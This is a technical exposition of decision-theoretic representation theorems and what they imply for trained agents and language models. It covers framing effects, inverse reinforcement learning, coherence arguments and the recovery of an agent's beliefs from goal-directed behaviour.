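In some decisions the outcomes are clear from the start, as with insurance, where they are sums of money. Blume and colleagues handle these cases by including the outcomes among the primitive actions. "$20" is then an action that brings $20 whatever the test results. This brings back constant acts, but only for the listed outcomes. The cook, for example, can list sums of money and leave out the six-egg omelet.

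For the language with random choices, they prove a theorem with these outcomes and a single utility function that doesn't depend on the state. Besides a version of cancellation for random choices and a continuity condition, it requires the following:

- There is a best and a worst listed outcome. Given any test that is not null, every primitive action ranks between them.
- The agent can compare any two lotteries over the listed outcomes.
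- It ranks these lotteries the same way given every test that is not null.

The second cook violates the first condition if $20 is the largest sum listed, since he prefers a six-egg omelet to $20.

Imposing the last two conditions on the outcomes alone isn't enough. Suppose an agent is indifferent between $10 and a bet that pays $20 if no guest comes and $0 otherwise, but can't compare this bet with the opposite bet. The agent must then have more than one probability for a guest, some above 1/2 and others below. If $20 has utility 1 and $0 has utility 0, the utility of $10 must equal the probability that no guest comes, so no single utility for $10 fits all of the agent's probabilities. Requiring the agent to compare $10 with every lottery between $0 and $20 rules this case out.

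If the agent can also compare all programs, we can find its probabilities from how it compares bets with random choices, much as we used a spinner to measure the first cook's confidence. We again have to assume that $20 has the same utility in every state.

Actions that aren't on the list become gambles on those that are. In one of Blume and colleagues' examples, an agent with no tests ranks 100 shares of Google between $50,000 and $0. To represent this, they add two states, one in which the shares bring $50,000 and one in which they bring nothing. The agent has no words for these states, though we might call them "Google is a good investment" and "Google is a bad investment". A second agent that has a test for whether Google is a good investment, and thinks about it explicitly, can have the same representation. So we can't infer from a constructed state that the agent has the corresponding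 concept.

Blume and colleagues have no such theorem for the language without random choices. They expect one to be hard to prove, for much the same reasons that a theorem like Savage's is hard to prove with finitely many acts. In the breakfast example, for instance, even if an omelet and porridge are listed outcomes, the ranking of the four programs shows only that the probability of a guest is above 1/2.

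### Different words for the same option

Savage treats two acts as the same if they have the same consequence in every state, but two programs can be distinct even if they differ only in wording. Blume and colleagues discuss a 1982 experiment in which McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group read how many of 100 patients would be alive after treatment, after one year and after five years: 90, 68 and 34 for surgery, and 100, 77 and 22 for radiation. Another group read the same data as numbers of deaths. In the first group, 18 percent chose radiation, compared with 44 percent in the second.

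In the constructive theory, "68 of 100 patients are alive after a year" and "32 of 100 patients are dead after a year" are separate tests. If the agent's theory includes their equivalence, cancellation requires it to be indifferent between programs that differ only in which of the two tests they use. If its theory doesn't include the equivalence, the agent may prefer one of these programs and still maximize expected utility. Although it doesn't have to rank impossible acts, an agent with such a preference must give positive probability to impossible states, in which one statement is true and the other false.

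An agent may also fail to see that two tests are logically equivalent, such as "(A and B) or C" and "not ((not A and not C) or (not B and not C))". Blume and colleagues allow for this by letting a state assign true or false to each test on a finite list, whether or not the assignments are logically consistent, and their theorems still hold.

They suggest measuring a framing effect by the probability of the states in which the two descriptions differ. With constructed outcomes, any positive probabilities fit the ranking, so the measure could be as close to 0 or 1 as we like. It becomes informative only with outcomes given in advance and random choices to compare them with.

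A language model receives its options as text, so rewording an option may make it a different option for the model. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models two versions of a vote in which everyone chooses A or B. Those who choose A survive, and those who choose B die if fewer than half choose B. The models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials when the wording stressed the voter's own survival, and in 68.8 percent when it mentioned that everyone survives if most people choose B. The effect varied by developer, from a rise of 10 percentage points for DeepSeek's models to a complete reversal for Mistral's.

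These models may have understood both versions. Choosing B is safe only if enough other voters choose it, and a model that reads the second version may expect the others to read it too and choose B. In that case, the wording changed the model's beliefs about the other voters.

Choices between a safe option and a gamble don't have this complication. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models on such choices in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. Conversational models were sensitive to the order of the options and to whether the wording mentioned gains or losses, while reasoning models were not. Comparisons between pairs of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference. More information doesn't reliably remove the effect of gain or loss wording in models that answer directly. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026)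 tested such models by letting them open up to four of seven cards with further details. The gap between gain and loss wording stayed within ten percentage points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit. An observer therefore has to check which wordings each model treats as equivalent before combining its choices into a single ranking.

### How much the axioms exclude

If a theorist may invent both the states and the outcomes, it seems that almost any ranking could count as maximizing expected utility. We can check this by counting how many of the 24 tie-free rankings of the four breakfast programs have a representation. The number depends on what we fix in advance.

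| What we settle beforehand | Rankings that fit, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how the tests in programs 2 and 3 are related | 24 |
| Both programs use the same test | 8 |
| Both use the same test, and the agent ranks the two dishes the same way in both states | 4 |

With a single test, cancellation rules out 16 rankings. For example, an agent can't rank "make an omelet" first and "make porridge" second. That ranking puts program 1 above program 2, which means the agent would rather have an omelet when there is no guest, but it also puts program 4 above program 3, which means the agent would rather have porridge in the same case.

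But suppose program 3 instead says "if someone is joining us for breakfast", and the agent doesn't connect this with having a guest. There are now four atoms, and every ranking fits. We can explain the ranking that was excluded before by supposing that the agent cares a lot about having an omelet when someone is joining it for breakfast but no guest is coming.

Cancellation therefore restricts an agent only as far as we have settled which descriptions it treats as equivalent. The axioms for listed outcomes restrict it further. Blume and colleagues argue that their theory is easier to test than Savage's. An experimenter using Savage's theory tests two hypotheses at once, that the subject maximizes expected utility and that the subject sees the problem as the experimenter does. In the constructive theory, choices among programs can count directly against expected utility if we fix the agent's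 theory first. If we instead revise it after every surprising choice, we can explain away almost anything except a cycle of preferences among the same programs.

### Actions that set variables

Blume and colleagues let a primitive action be any function from states to outcomes. Specifying what each action makes true gives the constructed outcomes more meaning. In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) consider actions of the form "make this statement true", such as "make the minimum wage $15". The outcome is the state that results. Many states have a $15 minimum wage, so Bjorndahl and Halpern use the agent's ranking to construct the one the agent treats as closest to the current state. Two people who disagree about whether a $15 minimum wage would make businesses close disagree about which state is closest.

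Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, instead describe the world with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values. Factors outside the model determine the exogenous variables, and equations determine the rest, the endogenous variables. A primitive action sets some of the endogenous variables, and "if … then … else" combines actions as before.

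In their example, the Federal Reserve chooses between a high and a low interest rate. A high rate keeps inflation low but lowers employment if economic growth is low. A low rate leads to high inflation and high employment. High employment has a utility of 2 and high inflation has a utility of −1. If q is the probability of high growth, a high rate has an expected utility of 2q, a low rate has 1, and the program "if growth is high, set a high rate, else set a low rate" has 1 + q.

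The theorem works in the other direction, from the ranking of programs to the equations. Suppose the bank is indifferent between setting a high rate and setting a high rate while also holding inflation low. It then acts as if a high rate already causes low inflation. Besides cancellation, Halpern and Piermont need four axioms, which use this test to determine what an action leads to:

- Model uniqueness. For each setting of the exogenous variables, at most one atom is not null. The agent therefore has no uncertainty about the equations themselves.
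- Definiteness. Every action leads to some value of each variable it doesn't set.
- Centeredness. Setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else.
- Recursivity. Causes never run in a circle.

A ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if the agent maximizes expected utility according to some set of such equations. The preprint *Subjective Causality* (2024) also shows that the equations are unique, apart from null cases, if and only if each action leads to only one value of each variable by this test. This condition fails if the bank doesn't care about inflation, because every value of inflation then passes the test. The theorem covers only single decisions, not plans with several steps.

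The probabilities, unlike the equations, are not unique. An outcome here is a setting of all the variables, including exogenous ones such as growth, which no action can change. An outcome's utility can therefore depend on growth, so any positive probabilities will fit if we adjust the utilities.

The theorem also requires the agent to rank actions that nobody can perform. The Federal Reserve can't set inflation directly, but it has to rank programs that set it directly. If we described the cook's problem this way, with the egg's condition as an exogenous variable and the omelet as an endogenous one, he would have to rank an action that produces a six-egg omelet whether or not the egg is rotten.

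## Which acts a trained agent chooses among

Every theorem so far assumes an agent that ranks a set of acts, but training produces a policy, not a ranking of the options the agent passes over. A problem with four possible policies is enough to show which of the theorems' assumptions a policy can meet.

### A hidden condition

An agent decides whether to treat patients for a condition it can't observe. A test gives signal 1 for half the patients and signal 0 for the rest. The condition is present with probability 0.8 after signal 1 and 0.2 after signal 0. The agent gets 1 for treating if the condition is present, −1 for treating if it is absent, and 0 for waiting.

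Treating has an expected payoff of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 after signal 1 and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 after signal 0. To get its contribution to a policy's value, multiply by the probability of the signal:

contribution of treating = P(signal) · (P(present given signal) − P(absent given signal)).

This is 0.3 for signal 1 and −0.3 for signal 0. Waiting contributes 0 after either signal. The value of a policy is the sum of its contributions over the two signals.

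| Policy | After signal 1 | After signal 0 | Value | Value if the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only after signal 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Always treat | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Never treat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat only after signal 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The last column shows an agent that trusts the test much less. It gives the condition a probability of 0.6 after signal 1 and 0.4 after signal 0, so treating contributes 0.1 after signal 1 and −0.1 after signal 0. Both agents rank the four policies in the same order, with the same tie. They would still agree if they could randomize between treating and waiting, because the second agent's contributions are exactly a third of the first's. They would disagree about a treatment whose utility is 0.4 lower. After signal 1, it is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to the first agent and 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 to the second,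 so only the first would still treat.

If we see only the policy that training produced, we know even less. Treating only after signal 1 is the best policy for any agent that gives the condition a probability above 0.5 after signal 1 and below 0.5 after signal 0, such as 0.99 and 0.49.

### The assumptions one at a time

| What the theorems assume | What a trained policy supplies | What might take its place |
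|---|---|---|
| A complete ranking of acts | One choice in each situation | More choices, with some options removed |
| Constant acts | None, if an outcome is a whole history | Two outcomes that are possible in every state |
| Cut-and-paste on every event | Cut-and-paste on events the agent can observe | Using observations as states |
| Finely divisible events | Finitely many observations | Random numbers the agent can see, or tests designed for finite data |
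| Preferences about every situation | Choices that training shaped only in the situations it included | Data from more environments |

If the agent's policy is to treat only after signal 1, we can infer at most that it ranks this policy at least as high as each of the other three. That settles three of the six pairwise comparisons among the four policies. To find out whether it would rather treat everyone or no one, we could make it commit to one action before it sees the signal. But an agent trained to act on signals may never have faced that choice, and its training may not have given it a preference.

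Forcing a choice can also hide the lack of a preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes someone who weighs options by several utility functions that disagree. If she has to choose, her choices look like a complete ranking of options she can't compare. The "completeness index" in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) is the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on the menu. It has a similar limitation if we read it as a test of Savage's P1, because a model that answers "A" or "B" at random gets a perfect score.

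Whether an agent has any constant acts depends on what counts as an outcome. In work on trained agents, an outcome is often a whole history, the sequence of everything the agent observes and does. A history that begins with signal 1 can't occur when the signal is 0, so there are no constant acts. Even "always treat" leads to different histories after different signals. If only the payoff counts as the outcome, waiting is a constant act, with a payoff of 0. But a payoff of 1 is possible only if the condition is present, and −1 only if it is absent, so waiting is the only constant act, and Gaifman and Liu need two.

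Cut-and-paste holds for some events but not others. Savage's framework has four states here, one for each combination of signal and condition, and 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign treating or waiting to them. Only four of these are policies. The others include treating exactly the patients who have the condition, which would be worth 0.5 but can't be carried out by an agent that sees only the signal. If we use the signals as states, every combination of actions is available, but each contribution then mixes the probability of the signal, the agent's belief about the condition and the value of the payoffs. Debreu's theorem doesn't apply either, since there are only two signals and two actions.

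An experimenter can add finely divisible events by showing the agent a random number along with the signal, but using them requires the agent to have preferences about bets on that number. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that conditions such as continuity have no content for a finite set of options, and proposes tests that need only finitely many choices. In one test, from Echenique and Saito, the agent spends a budget on claims that each pay $1 in a single state. The test gives the exact conditions under which some probability and some utility for money, with each extra dollar worth no more than the last, explain all the purchases.

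For example, suppose a claim that pays $1 if the condition is present costs twice as much as one that pays $1 if it is absent, and the agent buys 6 of the first and 4 of the second. It pays double for dollars it gets if the condition is present, though they are worth no more to it than dollars it gets if the condition is absent, so it must think presence at least twice as likely as absence. Later, the agent has more to spend and the two claims cost the same. It now buys 8 claims on presence and 12 on absence, which implies that it thinks presence no more likely than absence, so no single probability explains both purchases.

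But if the utility of money may depend on the state, both purchases make sense. The agent might value its first six dollars highly when the condition is present and further dollars much less. Andrews notes that Echenique and Saito also have a version of their test for this case. If an agent passes it, its choices are still consistent with any positive probabilities, as with every additive representation. Andrews knew of no published study that applied either kind of test to the choices of language models.

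### When every ranking fits

When outcomes are histories, constant acts are impossible, and the axioms may not rule out any ranking of the policies. Suppose each history includes a log of which policy the agent was running. No two policies then share an outcome, so we can assign utilities to the histories that fit any of the 24 rankings of the four policies without ties. Without the log, "always treat" and "treat only after signal 1" lead to the same histories after signal 1. Only 8 of the 24 rankings then have an additive representation, as with the four breakfast programs.

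Even these 8 rankings don't restrict what the agent does. Each of the four policies comes first in two of them, so if we see only the agent's choice, any choice is consistent with the axioms. The same holds for any deterministic policy. We can assign utility 1 to every history in which all the actions are the ones the policy prescribes, and 0 to every other history. The policy then has an expected utility of 1 in any environment, and no other policy can do better.

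A common reply is to decide in advance what the utility may depend on. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that coherence is about whether a utility function over something specific fits a system, not whether one over anything at all does. He chooses the situation at some later time. A different restriction, common in reinforcement learning, requires the utility of a history to be a sum of rewards, one for each step.

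### From histories to a reward per step

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out when preferences over histories reduce to such a sum. Their agent ranks lotteries over finite histories. If its ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), there is a utility u(h) for each history h. One can always define the reward for a step t as the amount it adds:

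r(t after h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

This reward can depend on everything that happened before, so an agent would need a perfect memory to compute it. For a reward that depends only on the current step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom. Suppose the same step t comes before each of two histories, A and B. The axiom requires that this multiply the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1, which depends on t but not on A or B. The five axioms hold if and only if there are rewards r(t) such that

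u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

The rewards are unique except for their unit. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) had derived a representation of this form from preferences without memory, and shown that a plain sum of rewards requires a stronger condition.

An agent can violate the fifth axiom without being confused. Suppose its utility is the square root of the total money it receives, and step t pays $9. Without t, a history that pays $16 has 4 − 0 = 4 more utility than one that pays nothing. After t, the totals are $25 and $9, and the difference is 5 − 3 = 2, so the factor would have to be 1/2. If the better history pays $40 instead, the difference is about 6.3 without t and 4 after it, so the factor would have to be about 0.63, and no single factor fits both cases.

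Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, describe someone who can take €50 for sure or gamble on €150. She might gamble if she already has €1,000 but not if she has nothing. Her choice depends on what happened before the decision, which a reward that depends only on the current step can't capture. According to *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), some objectives can't be expressed even by a utility over whole histories.

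Bowling and colleagues' theorem needs no constant acts, because it uses lotteries with known odds instead of states. But it requires the agent to rank every lottery over histories, including those no policy can produce. In the hidden-condition example, the agent must compare a lottery in which signal 1 is certain with one in which signal 0 is certain, a choice it never faces because it doesn't choose the signal. Karni and Schmeidler's hypothetical lotteries also require the agent to rank lotteries it can't bring about.

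### How far a policy fixes a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward from its behavior. Researchers in this field call the agent's current situation a state. We will keep the word "situation", since the agent's actions can change it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that even perfect knowledge of an optimal policy leaves the reward open. Choose any number Φ(s) for each situation s, and let

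r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β · (the expected value of Φ in the next situation),

where β is the rate at which the agent discounts the future. With no discounting, this could mean paying the agent $5 whenever it enters a certain room and charging it $5 whenever it leaves. The extra terms cancel along the way, and what remains depends only on where the agent started, so its best policy is unchanged.

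*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if an agent chooses partly at random, with better actions more probable, the rewards can otherwise change only in situations the policy never reaches. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that some ambiguity remains even with infinite data, including comparisons between histories.

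Random choices suggest how much better one action is than another, but only relative to the noise in the agent's choices, so they don't determine its belief if the noise level is unknown. Suppose the agent treats 90 percent of patients after signal 1. A standard model makes the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its value divided by a noise level. The value of treating must then exceed that of waiting by log 9, or about 2.2, times the noise level. An agent with a belief of 0.8 and a noise level of 0.27 fits, since 0.6/0.27 is about 2.2. An agent with a belief of 0.6 and a noise level of 0.09 also fits, since 0.2/0.09 is about 2.2.

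*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that, in this model, the logarithm of the policy is a reward that always fits perfectly. Here that reward is log 0.9 for treating and log 0.1 for waiting. Like the utility that assigns 1 to following the policy, it only restates what the agent does. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that rewards that fit equally well may predict different behavior in a new environment.

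These results all concern only the reward and take the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions as given. Recovering both requires further restrictions. We can infer the agent's beliefs if we know the reward, and we can infer more about the reward if we assume that those beliefs are accurate. An observer who ignores beliefs may mistake them for part of the reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) describes this danger in models of how people travel. In our example, someone who records only signals and actions might conclude that treating after signal 1 is worth 0.6 in itself. If a better test raises the probability of the condition after signal 1 to 0.95, treating is worth 0.9, but the inferred reward is still 0.6.

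How much the ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one is enough to compute an optimal policy. Data from several environments help in predicting behavior elsewhere. Observing the optimal policy under two discount rates, or under sufficiently different effects of the same actions, determines the reward up to a constant. Lazzati and Metelli similarly find that many utility functions, which describe attitudes to risk, fit a policy in one environment, and that some of them predict the wrong behavior once the rewards or the effects of actions change. Demonstrations from more environments narrow the set.

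### Situations absent from training

A signal that never occurred in training has probability zero there, so a policy's response to it doesn't affect the policy's value in training. In Savage's theorem, the signal would be a null event and would have no effect on preferences between acts. But if the signal occurs after training, the policy will still produce some action, which may not be predictable from its earlier choices.

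Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that the problem remains even if we know the agent's utility and assume it maximizes expected utility and has accurate beliefs about the effects of its actions in training. Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments. Two fifths of patients naturally have good blood pressure. The system is then used on patients who take a second drug that gives them all good blood pressure. Two sets of beliefs fit the training data equally well.

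| Share of patients who do well | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In training, on both sets of beliefs | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| With the second drug, on the first set | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| With the second drug, on the second set | 4/5 | 2/5 |

The training data show how patients with naturally good blood pressure respond, but not how the other three fifths would respond if a drug improved theirs. The system will therefore choose treatment 1 under one set of beliefs and treatment 0 under the other. Bellot and colleagues calculate that the advantage of treatment 1 under the system's beliefs could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. The range would be narrower if good blood pressure had been more common in the training data, and in some cases one can prove that the agent won't choose a certain action. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes competence at many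 different goals instead of rationality axioms.

### Does training push agents toward the axioms?

If training produced agents that satisfy the axioms, an observer would not have to check whether they do. *Math for AI safety* (2026) mentions two reasons to expect agents to maximize expected utility. One is that reinforcement learning scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward, although the agent's eventual goal may differ from that reward. The other is a family of results called coherence theorems. The usual argument is that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none. According to this argument, capable agents will avoid such strategies, so they will maximize expected utility.

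The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that no theorem supports the first step. The theorems of Savage, Bolker, and von Neumann and Morgenstern derive a representation from axioms and aren't about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, which is much of what the argument was meant to show. Critics answer that leaving out these assumptions is harmless, since any short statement of a theorem leaves some out, and that transitivity at least has independent arguments. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends every axiom by describing trades that would leave a violator worse off. Thornley objects that Gustafsson assumes completeness when arguing for the other axioms.

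Completeness is therefore the crucial condition. Suppose an agent has no preference between a piano and a holiday, and adding $10 to the holiday doesn't give it one. The agent isn't indifferent, because then the extra $10 would make it prefer the holiday. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Such an agent might trade the holiday with $10 for the piano, and then the piano for the holiday alone, losing $10. But it can avoid the loss by following the rule of never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. This rule doesn't require it to act against any of its preferences.

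Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents* that an agent with gaps in its preferences still has a reason to close them. In their example, two people share a pizza and either can veto a trade. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with each. They therefore refuse to trade mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni, and can get stuck with mushroom. They could instead agree in advance to accept each trade with a certain probability, chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. They would then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such gaps tend to disappear.

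In the discussion under the post, Thornley blames the loss on the veto rule. An agent that looks ahead can reject any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all of its utility functions and better by at least one of them, and choose arbitrarily among the rest. It then gets the pepperoni without closing the gap in advance. An agent that doesn't look ahead never learns what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change. Wentworth responds that real agents can look ahead and still not know which trades will come. Thornley answers that agents with complete preferences who don't know what is coming also get worse results than they could have.

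Thornley concedes that a designer or a training process might close the gaps, because either can account for trades the agent doesn't foresee. But whether this helps depends on which trades are common. Suppose an agent has a gap between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would later let it trade up to an improved A, so choosing A is a mistake. The other half of the time, the roles of A and B are reversed. Training the agent always to choose A, or always to choose B, would still leave it making a mistake half the time.

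In the hidden-condition example, a reward of 1 for correct treatment and −1 for unnecessary treatment pushes the agent to treat only after signal 1. The reward does not directly affect how the agent would compare treating everyone with treating no one. This suggests that training can make an agent's choices look like those of an expected-utility maximizer in the situations it includes without giving the agent the ranking the theorems assume.

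### Wentworth's toy theorem

Wentworth also proved a coherence theorem that doesn't involve trades or exploitation. The agent moves between situations for a fixed number of steps, and it always knows its current situation and exactly where each action leads. Only the final situation has value. Suppose the agent can get from any situation to any other in one step, but its policy is always to stay where it is. This policy is optimal only if each final situation is at least as good as all the others, which means the agent doesn't care where it ends up.

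The general proof works backward from the end, assigning to each situation at each time the best final value the agent can still reach. An optimal policy always moves to a situation where this value is as high as possible. If the policy sometimes picks X over Y and sometimes Y over X when both are within reach, X and Y must have the same value, and so must the final situations to which the policy leads from them. By the theorem, a policy is optimal only for uniform values if and only if such equalities link all the final situations. Otherwise, it is optimal for some non-uniform values.

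Wentworth writes that uncertainty about the current situation "completely destroys the proof". The hidden condition example shows why. Among patients who have the condition, 80 percent get signal 1 and receive treatment, while 20 percent get signal 0 and don't. If the signal leaves no trace in the final situation, "present and treated" and "present and untreated" are both achievable for all of these patients, and the policy sometimes produces one and sometimes the other. The proof's reasoning implies that the two results are equally good, but one has value 1 and the other 0, and the policy is still the best available. The agent's choices vary because its information varies, and the proof doesn't account for beliefs. Wentworth would like a theorem that derives a probability along with the values, which this one doesn't do. A commenter also objects that the theorem assumes values for final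 situations, whereas the representation theorems have to derive them from preferences.

### Evidence from language models

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reported that language models have coherent preferences, and that larger models have more coherent ones. It asked models to choose between pairs of statements and fitted utility functions to their answers. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reply that such representations are easy to obtain, and test whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 of the statements and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models compare every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. If a model's preferences are coherent, it should never choose a better version less often than a worse one.

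| Model | Consistent sequences without reasoning | Consistent sequences with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting a model reason before it answered helped more than making it larger. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) also found that models comply better with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms when they reason first. Ajayi and colleagues' criterion is strict, since one small dip makes a whole sequence inconsistent, but it doesn't test for preferential gaps. A model that chose each of the seven versions exactly half the time would pass, although Thornley would expect such insensitivity to every improvement from an agent with a gap.

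Whether a model's choices are transitive also depends on the questions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of moral dilemmas that differed in severity and in the order of presentation. Of the 60 resulting sets of choices, 36 were each consistent with a single ranking of moral principles. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of 12.

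## Reading beliefs off an agent that is given many goals

We can learn little about an agent's beliefs from a policy trained for a single goal. But many agents accept instructions, so we can give the same agent different goals and compare what it does. Suppose we tell the two cooks that they succeed if they raise their left hand and the sixth egg is good, or raise their right hand and it is rotten. The first cook, who is 90 percent sure the egg is good, will raise her left hand. The second has no reason to prefer either hand. So this goal can distinguish the two cooks, even though they ranked the nine acts identically. Because the only prize is success, no one has to imagine a six-egg omelet made with a rotten egg.

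In 2025 Richens and colleagues proved that a general version of this method recovers the probability of each possible outcome of an agent's actions, if the agent pursues enough different goals well enough.

### Goals, depth and failure rate

The environment has finitely many situations and at least two actions. Taking action a in situation s leads to situation s′ with a probability P(s′ given s and a) that never changes. The agent always knows which situation it is in, and it can eventually get from any situation to any other. For example, when a robot presses the button for an unreliable elevator, the doors open with probability P.

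A basic goal is to be in a certain situation or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. We can combine basic goals into a sequence, which the agent must complete in order, and offer several sequences as alternatives. The depth n of a goal is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence. The goal "eventually press the elevator button, then have the doors open at the next step" has depth 2.

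The agent's policy chooses an action based on the goal and on everything that has happened so far. Its failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal of depth n or less,

the agent's probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) · the best probability any policy could achieve.

An agent with δ = 0 succeeds as often as the best policy, while one with δ = 0.5 may succeed only half as often. Because δ is relative to the best policy, a goal being hard for every policy doesn't raise the agent's δ.

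### Reading a probability from either-or goals

We can find the value of P that the robot acts on by giving it goals of the following form, where k is a number from 0 to 25:

The agent meets the goal if it turns left now and the doors open on at most k of the next 25 presses, or if it turns right now and they open on more than k.

Turning doesn't affect the elevator and only determines which event the robot is betting on. After that, the robot only has to keep returning to the elevator and pressing the button, so its first turn shows which event it treats as more likely. We start with k = 0 and raise k until the robot turns left. If δ = 0, this happens when k reaches the median number of openings, and dividing that number by 25 gives an estimate of P.

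Suppose P = 0.5. The probability is about 0.345 for at most 11 openings, exactly 0.5 for at most 12, and about 0.655 for at most 13. A robot with δ = 0 turns right for every k up to 11 and left from 13 on. At 12 it may turn either way, so our estimate is 0.48 or 0.52.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error of such an estimate is never more than

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The first turn adds 1 to the depth and each press adds 2, so n = 51. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. The actual error is only 0.02, well below the bound, because the formula also covers less reliable agents. A robot with δ = 0.5 could start turning left anywhere from k = 11 to k = 14, which gives estimates from 0.44 to 0.56.

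Greater depth makes up for a high failure rate. If δ = 0.99 and P = 0.5, a depth of 5,001 still gives a bound of 0.1. With 2,500 presses, the doors are so unlikely to open more than 60 percent of the time that even this robot can't bet on it without exceeding its allowed failure rate.

Rare events are harder to detect. If P = 0.01, there is a 78 percent chance that the doors won't open at all in 25 presses. A competent robot turns left even at k = 0, so we estimate P as 0. At this depth, the robot doesn't need to know whether the doors open 1 percent of the time or never.

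A goal about 25 presses, written out in full, has 2²⁵ alternatives, or more than 33 million, one for each sequence of results. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that goals with two alternatives, a run of openings or a run of failures, are enough. If P = 0.2, one opening has a probability of 0.2, seven failures in a row have 0.21, and eight have 0.17. The robot will therefore bet on seven failures over one opening, but on one opening over eight failures. The first choice implies that P ≤ (1 − P)⁷ and the second that P ≥ (1 − P)⁸, so P must be between about 0.188 and 0.204. For an optimal agent, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n as the goal depth n increases.

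### Goals for the next step only

The method doesn't work if every goal concerns only the situation right after the agent's first action. For such a goal, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to lead to one of the desired situations. Offering alternatives within a goal doesn't help, because either result satisfies "the doors open or they stay closed", so the robot never has to bet on one result against the other.

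If the robot presses the button hard when we want the doors open, we can infer that a hard press is at least as likely to open them as a gentle one. But the probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.2 and 0.1, or equal, with the robot breaking the tie arbitrarily. Richens and colleagues use such ties to prove that even a policy that is optimal for all goals of this kind gives no information about the size of any single probability. The elevator goals avoid the problem by attaching a different first move to each event, which requires a sequence of more than one step.

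### Testing the method

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, using ten agents with different data for each amount.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee, but the method still worked. Agents with more experience could handle deeper goals, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 4 percent.

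The next table gives the average error for agents with different amounts of experience.

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 3,000 | 0.097 | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

For a given amount of experience, the error soon levels off as the goals get deeper, probably because these agents planned with their own estimates of the probabilities, which were not given to the method. Deeper goals bring our estimate closer to the agent's, but they can't correct the agent's mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that we can read off a model that an agent has and uses. It doesn't test whether agents built without an explicit model contain one.

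### Success and failure as two constant acts

The elevator goals have the same form as the bets in Savage's first stage. The states are the possible results of the 25 presses, and the two consequences are success and failure. Turning left yields success in some states and failure in the others. But if k = 25, turning left yields success in every state and turning right yields failure in every state. Both acts are then constant, and any agent with δ below 1 chooses the better one. They have the same role as the two sums of money in the cash-bet version of Gaifman and Liu's theorem.

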